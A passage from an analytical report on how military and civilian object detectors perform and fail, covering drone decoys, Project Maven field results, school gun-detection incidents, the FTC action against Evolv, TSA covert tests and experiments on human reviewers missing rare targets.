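The best-documented decoys in the war fool radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed Russian types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, which Russia has mixed with armed drones since 2024. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly and makes a small drone look much like an armed Shahed on radar. Media reports have put decoys at up to half of the drones launched.

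Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000, compared with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western interceptor missile. The cost ratio divides what the defender spends on stopping a decoy by what the decoy cost:

$$\text{cost ratio}=\frac{\text{interceptors used per decoy}\times\text{price of one interceptor}}{\text{price of one decoy}}$$

A defender who fires one $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker, and one who fires a $3 million missile spends 300 times as much. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so even if it took three Stings to stop each decoy, the defender would spend only 0.75 times as much as the attacker. These ratios would be higher for a cheaper decoy, and they leave out the damage that an armed drone causes if the defender runs out of interceptors.

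Suppose 100 drones arrive, half of them decoys, and the defender has 60 interceptors that never miss. If the defender cannot tell the drones apart, the interceptors will stop about 30 armed drones and about 20 will get through. Now suppose a camera-based detector checks each drone first, and it rejects 80% of the decoys but also 10% of the armed drones. The defender then fires at 45 armed drones and 10 decoys, and only 5 armed drones get through. A visual detector could be valuable against decoys built for radar, although it would give the opponent a reason to change how the armed drones look.

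Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and describes an earlier deception there. In January 2025 he radioed from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that his unit was due to occupy. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out to check the trench. Their reaction showed that Russian troops held the position and were listening to the radio.

Maurin argues that armies should aim such deception at automated systems as well as at commanders. A decoy might produce a false detection or, if the system rejects it, at least use up computing time or an analyst's attention. He says that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal and that he has not observed it. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known decoy. He founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal.

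Decoys may also need more than the right shape to fool a capable opponent. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough, because algorithms would discount it immediately. He wanted decoys to imitate an aircraft's signature and its pattern of daily activity. By the same reasoning, a defender who detects an aircraft that never moves, refuels or warms up has reason to check it again before firing.

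### How military detectors perform in use

Most published performance figures concern Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after the first combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said at the time that the location had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, and different animals. Deep Blue Horizon (2017), a blog that reposted his remarks, quotes him as saying that the first five days were important for refining the algorithm.

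In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson gives a less favourable account of an early deployment in Somalia. She says the software assessed each video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. If a detector finds an object in 80% of frames, for example, its box disappears in about six of the 30 frames each second. The software also marked far too many objects, and the analysts soon stopped using it. After the developers adjusted the display and the analysts tried again, the algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

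In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps described a test on satellite images. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that precision was 44% for the AI alone and about 85% for people alone. When the AI showed people where to look, precision exceeded 95% and the work took about one hour instead of more than five.

These percentages probably measure precision in its usual sense, the share of reported targets that are real. On that reading, more than half of the AI's reports were wrong and analysts removed nearly all the false ones, but the figures do not measure how many targets the AI missed. If the AI had instead found only 44% of the targets, analysts who checked only the locations it reported could not have raised the share to 95%. They could have done so by also searching elsewhere, but O'Callaghan said that they no longer had to look through 700 square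 kilometres of imagery.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental US Air Force model performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test in December 2021, blamed the training data.

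A user who trusted that confidence would expect 10 wrong answers in every 100 but get about 75. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.8 would remove few of these errors. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it does not show how much of the failure came from the angle. But an operator who moves a detector to a new aircraft may also change all three.

The most widely quoted comparison dates from about 2024. Nordot, relaying Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's rate falling to 30% in snow. The summary gives no false-alarm rate or figure for soldiers in snow. People also find white vehicles hard to see against snow, so the gap between soldiers and Maven in those conditions could be wider or narrower than in the published figures.

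Background affects accuracy in warm places too. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also had trouble recognising Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Battle damage changes how targets look, so a detector trained on intact vehicles may become less accurate as the fighting goes on.

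Accounts from 2025 and 2026 give fewer numbers. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition on the autonomous drones the US was developing had not been successful. In a demonstration in the summer of 2025, Maven algorithms sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers, but developers had difficulty installing them on different manufacturers' drones. Sea spray on the lens of a small drone boat could also interrupt tracking. Developers have since retrained and replaced these models, so the older percentages are poor estimates of current performance. The drop in performance in unfamiliar conditions is better evidence about current systems, because it recurs from 2017 onwards and also appeared in the 2026 tests by Liezenga and colleagues on new military footage.

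### Kosovo in 1999

After NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, investigators could check on the ground how well deception had worked. Pilots and analysts had identified the targets without deep-learning detectors. Yugoslav forces had hidden their tanks and put out dummies, including artillery made from logs on old truck wheels. Near the end of the campaign, US officials claimed that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks.

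A US Air Force team then visited the sites. In September 1999, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, revised the figure to 93 tanks hit. *Newsweek* reported in May 2000 that an unpublished Air Force assessment had found only 14 destroyed tanks. The two later figures measure different things. NATO combined evidence from the ground with pilots' reports, cockpit video and other intelligence, while the lower figure relied on what the investigators found. The Yugoslav army could have taken damaged tanks with it when it withdrew, so 14 may be too low.

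Some of the gap between 14 and 93 may be due to removed wrecks, repeated hits on one vehicle, or pilots who mistook a truck for a tank, so the gap does not measure how many attacks hit decoys. Even with access to the ground, the investigators could not produce a count that everyone accepted.

### Why war reports rarely give rates

Ukraine cannot send inspectors to a road 100 kilometres behind Russian lines, and most of what the public sees is video that one side chose to release. Successful strikes are more likely to appear in such video, because when the software misses a striped truck there is probably no clip to publish.

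There is also no control group for testing whether striped paint protects trucks. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian summary of reporting by *The Telegraph*, states that the monitoring group Tochnyi counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Almost all of May had passed before the first pictures of striped trucks appeared, and the count does not show how many trucks used the roads. Units might also paint the trucks that travel the most dangerous routes, in which case painted trucks could suffer heavier losses than plain ones even if the paint worked.

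Even perfect records might not quickly settle whether painted stripes protect trucks. Suppose that 5% of trucks have stripes and drones hit 130 trucks in a month. About 6 or 7 of the trucks hit should be striped if the paint has no effect, and about 3 if it halves a truck's risk. But even with no effect, three or fewer striped trucks would be hit in about 11% of such months, so one month's count could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

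Secrecy and self-interest limit the evidence further. US Central Command reported that it had struck more than 12,000 targets in Iran in 2026 by early April, and that AI tools had sped up its work. Readers cannot tell from this total how many targets the software missed or how many of its reports were wrong. Officials want to show that their systems work, manufacturers want to sell them, and both have reasons to conceal failures that an opponent could exploit.

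An army could measure how the striped paint affects detection with recordings it already has. Analysts would mark every truck in the raw video, including those the detector missed, and compare the miss rates for striped and plain trucks at similar distances and in similar light. This would separate the detector's errors from the operator's decisions, which a count of strikes does not do. Publishing the result would show the army's opponent which patterns work.

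## Incidents, covert tests and investigations in civilian security

Failures at schools and airports are easier to investigate than failures in war. Officials can inspect the cameras, question the staff and read the alert log. Undercover testers can carry a mock weapon through a checkpoint to see whether anyone stops them. The resulting reports explain causes in more detail than battlefield accounts, but they rarely give failure rates. Some rely on statements from companies and school districts that blame each other.

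### The Nashville school shooting

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a classmate, wounded another and then shot himself. The school used software from Omnilert that searches ordinary security-camera video for guns, but it did not detect the shooter's gun. The district had agreed a two-year, $1 million contract in 2023, according to Gizmodo.

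The district and the company explain the miss differently. The district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Musa's report for CNN. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible from the cameras' positions and denied that the software had failed to recognise it.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If distance was the problem, closer cameras or longer lenses would help. On the 1,920-pixel camera in the earlier clothing example, a 20-centimetre pistol would span about 38 pixels at 5 metres and fewer than 10 at 20 metres. But if a jacket or another person hid the gun, a better camera would not have shown it until the shooter drew it, and only a search or a different kind of sensor could have given an earlier warning.

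A student injured by the shooter has since sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations. He alleges that the technology failed to detect the handgun before the first shots, NewsChannel 5 reports. In a reply quoted by WPLN, Omnilert said that the district chose which of its existing cameras would run the software, and that the same camera sent alerts when police officers drew their guns after the shooting. The alerts are good evidence that the camera and software were working that day, but they do not show whether the shooter's gun was hidden or merely far away, because the officers may have stood closer and held their weapons in plain view.

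Even if Omnilert is right that its detector did not fail, the district may still have lacked the protection it paid for. The district could not have learned this from a benchmark score, because the object is visible in benchmark images. WPLN reports that the district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added a second gun detection system.

### The false alarm in Baltimore County

Nine months later, Omnilert's software made the opposite error at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that the human review worked and the communication after it did not:

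| Time on 20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal acted 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone. Anyone who did that could miss the separate cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, although the district meant most of these messages only to inform staff. The inspector general recommended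 reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the company's app instead of text messages.

News outlets reported that the software mistook the bag for a gun, and a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general instead attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. He was holding an unidentified item near his hip, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Both explanations are inferences, because a detector produces a score without a reason. Investigators could test them by running the detector on the same image with the item blanked out, and then with the hand altered but the item unchanged.

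The inspector general also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software detects objects and does not use race. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part and questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students. But a detector can raise more false alarms for one group without using race as an input, for example because dark objects stand out less against dark skin in poor light. Only a comparison of false-alarm rates between groups could show whether this one does.

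Staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the total were 5,000, the district's more than 7,000 cameras would have averaged less than one alert each in over two years, and fewer than 50 alerts would have required a call. When targets are rare, as guns are in schools and hostile vehicles are on a road, false alerts can outnumber real ones even if each camera seldom raises an alert. A lower threshold might make the system more likely to detect a distant gun like the one in Nashville, but it would also send reviewers more images like the one from Kenwood.

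### The action against Evolv

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv Technologies over its claims about its Evolv Express walk-through scanner. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry. Because it is not a camera system, printed patterns are irrelevant to it. The case still matters to buyers of visual detectors because it shows how a supplier's claims can differ from customers' experience.

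Evolv had placed its scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states. According to the FTC, the company claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The agency alleged that the scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly failed to detect. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

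That percentage probably means that half of the people without weapons set off an alarm. It is less likely to mean that half of the alarms were false, because the other half would then have found real weapons, and few schools would complain about that result. On the first reading, 1,000 students arriving in the morning would cause about 500 unnecessary stops. At 30 seconds each, the stops would take more than four hours of staff time and cancel much of the promised saving.

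The FTC also alleged, according to Ferguson's summary, that Evolv advertised a study by a university-style research centre for sports security as fully independent, although Evolv had helped to design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings. A buyer who relied on the study would have had little reason to run a separate test.

A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or labour costs without competent and reliable evidence. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has ruled on how well the scanner works. In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company says the FTC objected to past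 marketing and did not challenge the product's core efficacy. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which, as Ferguson describes it, alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

The order also let some schools cancel their contracts. It excluded those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or bought more after trying the first ones. Evolv reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers kept their contracts, but a school that has never tested a scanner with a weapon has little idea of what the scanner misses.

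Records of weapons found do not show what share was missed either. NBC 5 Chicago obtained data from a school district in Rockford, Illinois, which spent more than $2.5 million on Evolv scanners for five high schools. The scanners found five knives and repeatedly raised false alarms on devices such as laptops. Finding five knives is consistent with a detection rate of 50%, which would mean the scanners missed about five others, or 10%, which would mean they missed about 45.

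### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

A covert test measures misses directly, because the testers know what they carried. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its own airport screening. Undercover testers try to get guns, imitation bombs and other threat items past screening at a passenger checkpoint or in checked baggage. At the time, one TSA office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the screening system, including its exposure to threats that intelligence agencies had reported. Another checked whether screeners followed standard procedures. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, runs separate covert tests.

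The basic score is the detection rate:

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{\text{tests in which screening caught the item}}{\text{all valid tests}}$$

This score measures the scanner, the screener and the search procedure together. A failed test may mean that the scanner gave no alarm, that the screener dismissed a correct alarm, or that nobody searched the bag afterwards. To judge an automated detector, testers would have to record which of these happened.

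GAO calculated detection rates for 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and about 3,600 from the first half of 2018. With 12,000 tests, chance would shift the rate by less than one percentage point, but more tests do not correct bias in how people run them. Screeners may, for example, recognise a tester who works at their airport. GAO compared airport staff's results with those of headquarters teams running the same tests and concluded that the office responsible could not ensure the quality of its results. Warnings can also invalidate a test. Defense Daily reported that TSA officials disclosed the method used in 2006 tests of airport access controls and a description of one tester.

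Most results are secret because an attacker could use a list of items and detection rates to choose what to carry. DHS classifies the detection rates and the weaknesses that the tests reveal, and GAO left both out of its public report. The best-known figures therefore come from leaks to ABC News. In 2015, the network reported that screeners had failed to stop testers 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. For the 2017 tests, Fortune (2017) relayed an unnamed source's estimate that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%. The official summary from DHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's office, gives no rate and reports only weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures.

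These figures are out of date, and the improvement between them is uncertain. If each round had consisted of 40 attempts, a difference as large as the one between 95% and 80% would arise by chance about 9% of the time, even if screening had not changed. The testers may also have used different items or methods in the two rounds. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the miss rate at a current checkpoint, and both are even less reliable for the software in an X-ray machine.

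Later audits have found further problems, but no rates have been made public. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again reported weaknesses in screeners, procedures and equipment. In November 2025, the inspector general issued a classified report on new checkpoint tests. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a concern that screening procedures had changed faster than the equipment could support. DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, and by March 2026 the inspector general had received no formal response from TSA.

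A similar delay had occurred earlier at TSA. The agency's own testers had submitted nine weaknesses to a new process for correcting them, and by September 2018 it had formally resolved none. In some cases TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. A buyer who pays for covert tests therefore needs to name someone who is allowed to read the results and has the authority to fix the problems.

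Automated border surveillance also needs covert tests, because interception counts leave out everyone the system missed. Agents could cross the monitored area at recorded times, by day and night and on different routes, and then compare their log with the system's alerts.

### What a test of adversarial patterns would miss

None of the public accounts of these cases identifies an attack computed to fool the detector. In Nashville, the gun was too far away or out of view. At Kenwood, an ordinary object in an ambiguous pose scored above the threshold, and a message went unread. Evolv's customers had to choose between missed knives and constant false alarms. Researchers have attacked X-ray detectors in the laboratory, but DHS's testers got mock weapons through checkpoints that had weaknesses in staff, equipment and procedures.

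A buyer who tests only for adversarial patterns could therefore approve a system that fails for simpler reasons. Suppose that people carry guns onto a site on 100 occasions. On 50 of them, the gun stays out of view until someone uses it. On 30, a camera sees it from so far away that the detector has only a 30% chance of reporting it. On the other 20, the view is close and clear, and the detector reports 90% of the guns. The system detects:

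$$(50\times0)+(30\times0.3)+(20\times0.9)=27\ \text{guns}$$

If one carrier in twenty used an adversarial pattern that always worked, the system would lose one or two of these 27 detections, and a perfect defence against such patterns would recover only those. Moving the cameras so that half of the distant views became close ones would add nine detections. Neither measure would help detect the 50 guns that nobody could see.

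The proportions are invented, and they would differ at a site that faces a capable opponent. Someone who studies a military base for months may learn which detector it uses. But they can also hide a weapon under a coat, which takes no effort and works against every version of the software. Pattern tests still belong in the assessment of such a site, after ordinary tests have shown where the detector works.

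An ordinary test should also cover what happens after the alert. Testing the detector with a phone, an umbrella and a crisp packet would have given Baltimore County an idea of its false alarms. The failure that sent officers to Kenwood would have shown up only in an exercise where reviewers cancelled an alert and someone then checked what the principal and the police believed.

### Missing records

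The public learned of the false alarm at Kenwood because police pointed guns at a student. Most of the district's thousands of other alerts attracted no attention. Misses become public mainly when someone uses the weapon, so if a student carries a gun into school undetected and takes it home again, nobody learns of the miss. Successes are also hard to check. After the Kenwood incident, a county councilman said that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert had helped to prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement that quotes him describes none of them.

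As with the strikes on Russian trucks, the denominator is unknown, because there is no count of how many people carried weapons past a school's detector. Two districts with equally good detectors could have very different records because more students brought weapons to school in one of them.

A successful adversarial pattern and a gun hidden under a jacket would both leave no alert in the log. Investigators could tell the two apart if the operator kept the raw video and the detector's scores below the alert threshold. If the video showed a large, clear gun that scored close to zero, investigators would have reason to examine what surrounded it. In Nashville, they could use the same records to check whether the gun was in view and how many pixels it covered.

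## Experiments on the people who review alerts

Organisations that use automated detectors often offer the assurance that a person makes the final decision. Brave1's spokesperson offered it when discussing Russia's striped trucks. A reviewer who must approve each alert can prevent a strike on a school bus, but can do nothing about a truck that the detector never reported. If *d* is the share of targets that the detector reports, and *r* is the share of those that the reviewer accepts as real, then:

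$$\text{share of targets found}=d\times r$$

The system's detection rate is the detector's rate multiplied by the share of true alerts the reviewer accepts, so reviewing alerts cannot raise it. If a detector reports 95% of hostile vehicles and a reviewer accepts 90% of the true alerts, together they find 85.5%. If a pattern halves the detector's rate, the system finds only 47.5% even when the reviewer accepts every true alert.

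In return, reviewers remove false alarms, and the US Army's 2021 test suggests they can do this very well. But *r* is seldom close to 1 when real targets are rare.

### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rayed baggage, and varied how often a tool appeared. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a similar comparison with specialists, who read the same cancer cases once in their normal clinical work and once in a set with many cancers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of them extremely rare.

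| Searchers | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools | 7% (half of the pictures had one) | 30% (1% had one) |
| Mammography specialists | 12% (many cancers in the set) | 30% (clinical frequency) |
| Players of a screening game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

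The game compares different objects, so some of its gap may be because the rarest items were also harder to recognise. The mammography result doesn't have this problem, because the specialists read the same cases twice.

Airport screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, gave officers five sets of X-ray images. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers found more of the threats in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a simulation of multi-camera video surveillance in which participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

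Alert reviewers work under much the same conditions. In the running example of 100,000 vehicles a day, just under 1% of the alerts are real, about the same as in the rare condition of the 2005 experiment. The box on the screen spares the reviewer the search, but an experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva suggests that this does not solve the problem. Their participants picked out the object that looked most like the target and then decided whether it was one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that the rare-target effect returned at the second step, the decision that an alert leaves to the reviewer.

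If reviewers rejected 30% of the true alerts at the looser setting, the system would find between six and seven of the ten hostile vehicles a day instead of nine or ten. The stricter setting described earlier produces 8 true alerts among 108, or about one in 13. It would find more hostile vehicles than the looser setting if reviewers rejected fewer than about 17% of its true alerts. A buyer therefore can't set the threshold well without testing the reviewers along with the detector.

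Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of work on X-ray screening, finds that people inspect fewer objects and answer "clear" sooner when threats are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to mind wandering. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that people sometimes press the "absent" button out of habit. A button to undo the last answer would be a simple remedy for such errors. Wolfe argues in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over the effect of rarity, so telling reviewers to try harder probably would not help much.

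### Floods of false alarms

False alarms take up reviewers' time and make real targets an even smaller share of the alerts. The 500 decoys in the earlier example would raise the day's alerts from about 1,009 to 1,484. One reviewer who works eight hours and spends thirty seconds on each alert can check 960. That is 95% of the alerts on an ordinary day, including about nine of the true ones, but 65% on the day of the decoys, including about six of the true ones, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. To check every alert that day, the reviewer would have to spend only 19 seconds on each.

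An opponent can waste reviewers' time with crude dummies, because anything that scores above the threshold takes the same thirty seconds to review, even if a person would recognise the fake immediately. Staff can limit the damage by grouping repeated alerts from one stationary object, so that they review a plywood tank once instead of fifty times. However, if a real tank parked where the dummy had stood, its alerts would be dismissed along with the dummy's. The software should therefore reopen the alert whenever the object moves or its appearance changes.

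There is less evidence on trust. The analysts in Somalia who stopped using an early version of Maven had seen it mark far too many objects. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which people distrusted a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally reliable. Reviewers see every false alarm but almost none of the misses, so they may lose trust in a sensitive detector that often raises false alarms and keep trusting one that raises few but misses half of its targets.

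### Following wrong advice

Too much trust causes different errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and warn that it can make knowledgeable people commit obvious mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents with the US Patriot air defence system in 2003, which killed three people. The automated identification failed, and the operators usually left the system in its automatic settings.

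Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance on advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. People changed it 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those with some familiarity, and 22% for the most familiar.

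A changed answer isn't necessarily an error, though. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that separates good advice from bad. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the same task as 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

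The researchers suggest that military training helped but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and took the survey three years later. They were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The comparison includes 516 cadet trials, roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include trials in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

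The larger gap, for a detector that misses targets, is that neither experiment tested how people respond when the system raises no alert. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, but a reviewer receives none when the detector misses a target. Automation bias includes failing to act because the system raised no alarm, and measuring that failure requires an experiment in which the system misses targets without participants being told. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of a detector that has worked well for months may therefore be especially unprepared when an opponent finds a way to evade it.

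Some suppliers propose to show the reviewer how uncertain the detector is. The nearest evidence here is how people responded to descriptions of the aid. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the aid was described as having "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. In the matched public sample, the description made almost no difference. The researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on the aid's accuracy. A displayed score could mislead reviewers in the same way, as it would have with the overconfident Air Force model.

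### People who look at the raw image

A person may still do better than the detector against an adversarial pattern, because people recognise a truck or an intruder differently from a model. A guard can still see someone wearing one of the shirts that hid people from older detectors. Even without adversarial patterns, soldiers identified tanks more reliably than Maven did in the comparison that Bloomberg reported.

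A person who watches the raw video can catch what the detector misses. If a pattern makes the detector miss every vehicle that carries it, someone who reviews only alerts will find none of those vehicles. Someone who watches the video and misses the same share as participants in the surveillance simulation did, about 45% of threats, would still find about 55% of the vehicles.

None of these comparisons measured how often people find targets that a pattern has hidden from a detector. The advantage also has limits. A pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage may help to hide a soldier from both people and detectors, and neither can recognise a truck three pixels long. Few organisations can pay someone to watch every camera. Having people watch the raw video makes most sense at a few important places, such as a gate, or when a radar reports something that the camera's detector did not.

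Reviewers should form an opinion before seeing the box or the score. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the designs that best reduced automation bias made people verify the output independently. In both aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer first, so the over-reliance measured is what remained after any benefit from doing so. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so the size of that benefit is unknown. If a first look adds ten seconds to each alert, the 1,009 alerts of an ordinary day will take nearly three more hours to review.

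### Test images and second readers

Airport security in many countries uses threat image projection, in which software inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener that it was a test. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and send those who do badly for more training. Becker and colleagues studied whether such tests also help people find real targets.

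In an eye-tracking experiment, 32 students searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. When the researchers mixed 50 test images with feedback into 150 ordinary ones, the students found 75.6% of the rare targets in the ordinary images, up from 68.0%. False alarms did not increase significantly. In another experiment by the same researchers, with 160 participants, the benefit depended on which letter appeared in the test images, and detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in them.

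Tests with ordinary trucks may not help reviewers spot trucks in unfamiliar paint. One possible solution is to train reviewers on harmless objects. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes how novices learned 14 categories of permitted items and could then search bags effectively without having studied particular threats. A surveillance team could similarly learn what normal traffic on its road looks like.

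If alert reviewers gained as much as the students, a rejection rate of 30% would fall to about 23%, and the system would find roughly two more hostile vehicles every three days. With one test image for every three real ones, the reviewers would have to check about 336 extra images a day, which would take 2.8 hours. Letters on a plain screen are very different from video of trucks, so an operator should measure the gain before adopting test images permanently.

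The images also have to be convincing. The UK research centre CREST cautions in *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets* that projected threats may not yet look real enough to make people expect more targets. It adds that short bursts of tests, spaced further apart, work just as well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that earlier experiments with bursts also produced more false alarms. Somebody also has to collect the results, and a 2016 GAO report charts the share of US airports that failed to report theirs between 2009 and 2014.

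The operator can test both the detector and the reviewer, and see which of them failed, by inserting a test clip into the video before it reaches the detector. A clip inserted directly into the alert queue tests only the reviewer.

Several other remedies have disappointed. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* tested one that showed searchers the parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Forced delays did not remove the low prevalence effect either. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for some targets helped people detect rare ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports success with both methods, though an employer would struggle to keep giving the same staff false feedback without being found out.

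Experiments disagree on whether a second reviewer helps. If two reviewers each rejected 30% of true alerts independently, both would reject only 9%. However, the rarity of true alerts affects both reviewers, so they may reject the same ones, and some experiments found no benefit from adding a second person. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than double screening. A second reviewer adds another 8.4 hours of review per day, about three times as much as the test images add.

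### Sampling footage the system passed as clear

Test images and second readers improve *r*, but reviewers can find the detector's own misses only by looking at footage that produced no alert. In the earlier example, randomly checking 990 unreported vehicles would take more than eight hours and have a 1 in 20 chance of including any of the five hostile ones. If the reviewer then recognised a hostile vehicle only 27% of the time, the game players' success rate on their rarest items, the chance of finding one would fall to about 1 in 75.

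Sampling works far better where targets are common. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 vehicles are hostile, as might happen near a front line, and the detector misses half of them. A sample of 990 would contain about five missed hostile vehicles. A reviewer who recognises 70% of such vehicles would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

Operators can also draw more of the sample from items that score just below the threshold, as many missed targets do. The half-covered truck, for example, scored 0.42. If three of the five missed vehicles were among the 2,000 highest-scoring unreported items, checking 990 of those items would give the same reviewer a 72% chance of finding at least one. But a strong adversarial pattern may push a target's score close to zero, so part of the sample should remain random.

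Even if a reviewer finds no hostile vehicles in a random sample of 990 vehicles, the detector could still be missing up to about 300 a day, at 95% confidence, or up to about 430 if the reviewer recognises only 70% of the hostile vehicles in the sample. The operator can measure that percentage by hiding known test clips in the sample and counting how many the reviewer reports.

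## Red-team testing, defences and tampering with training data

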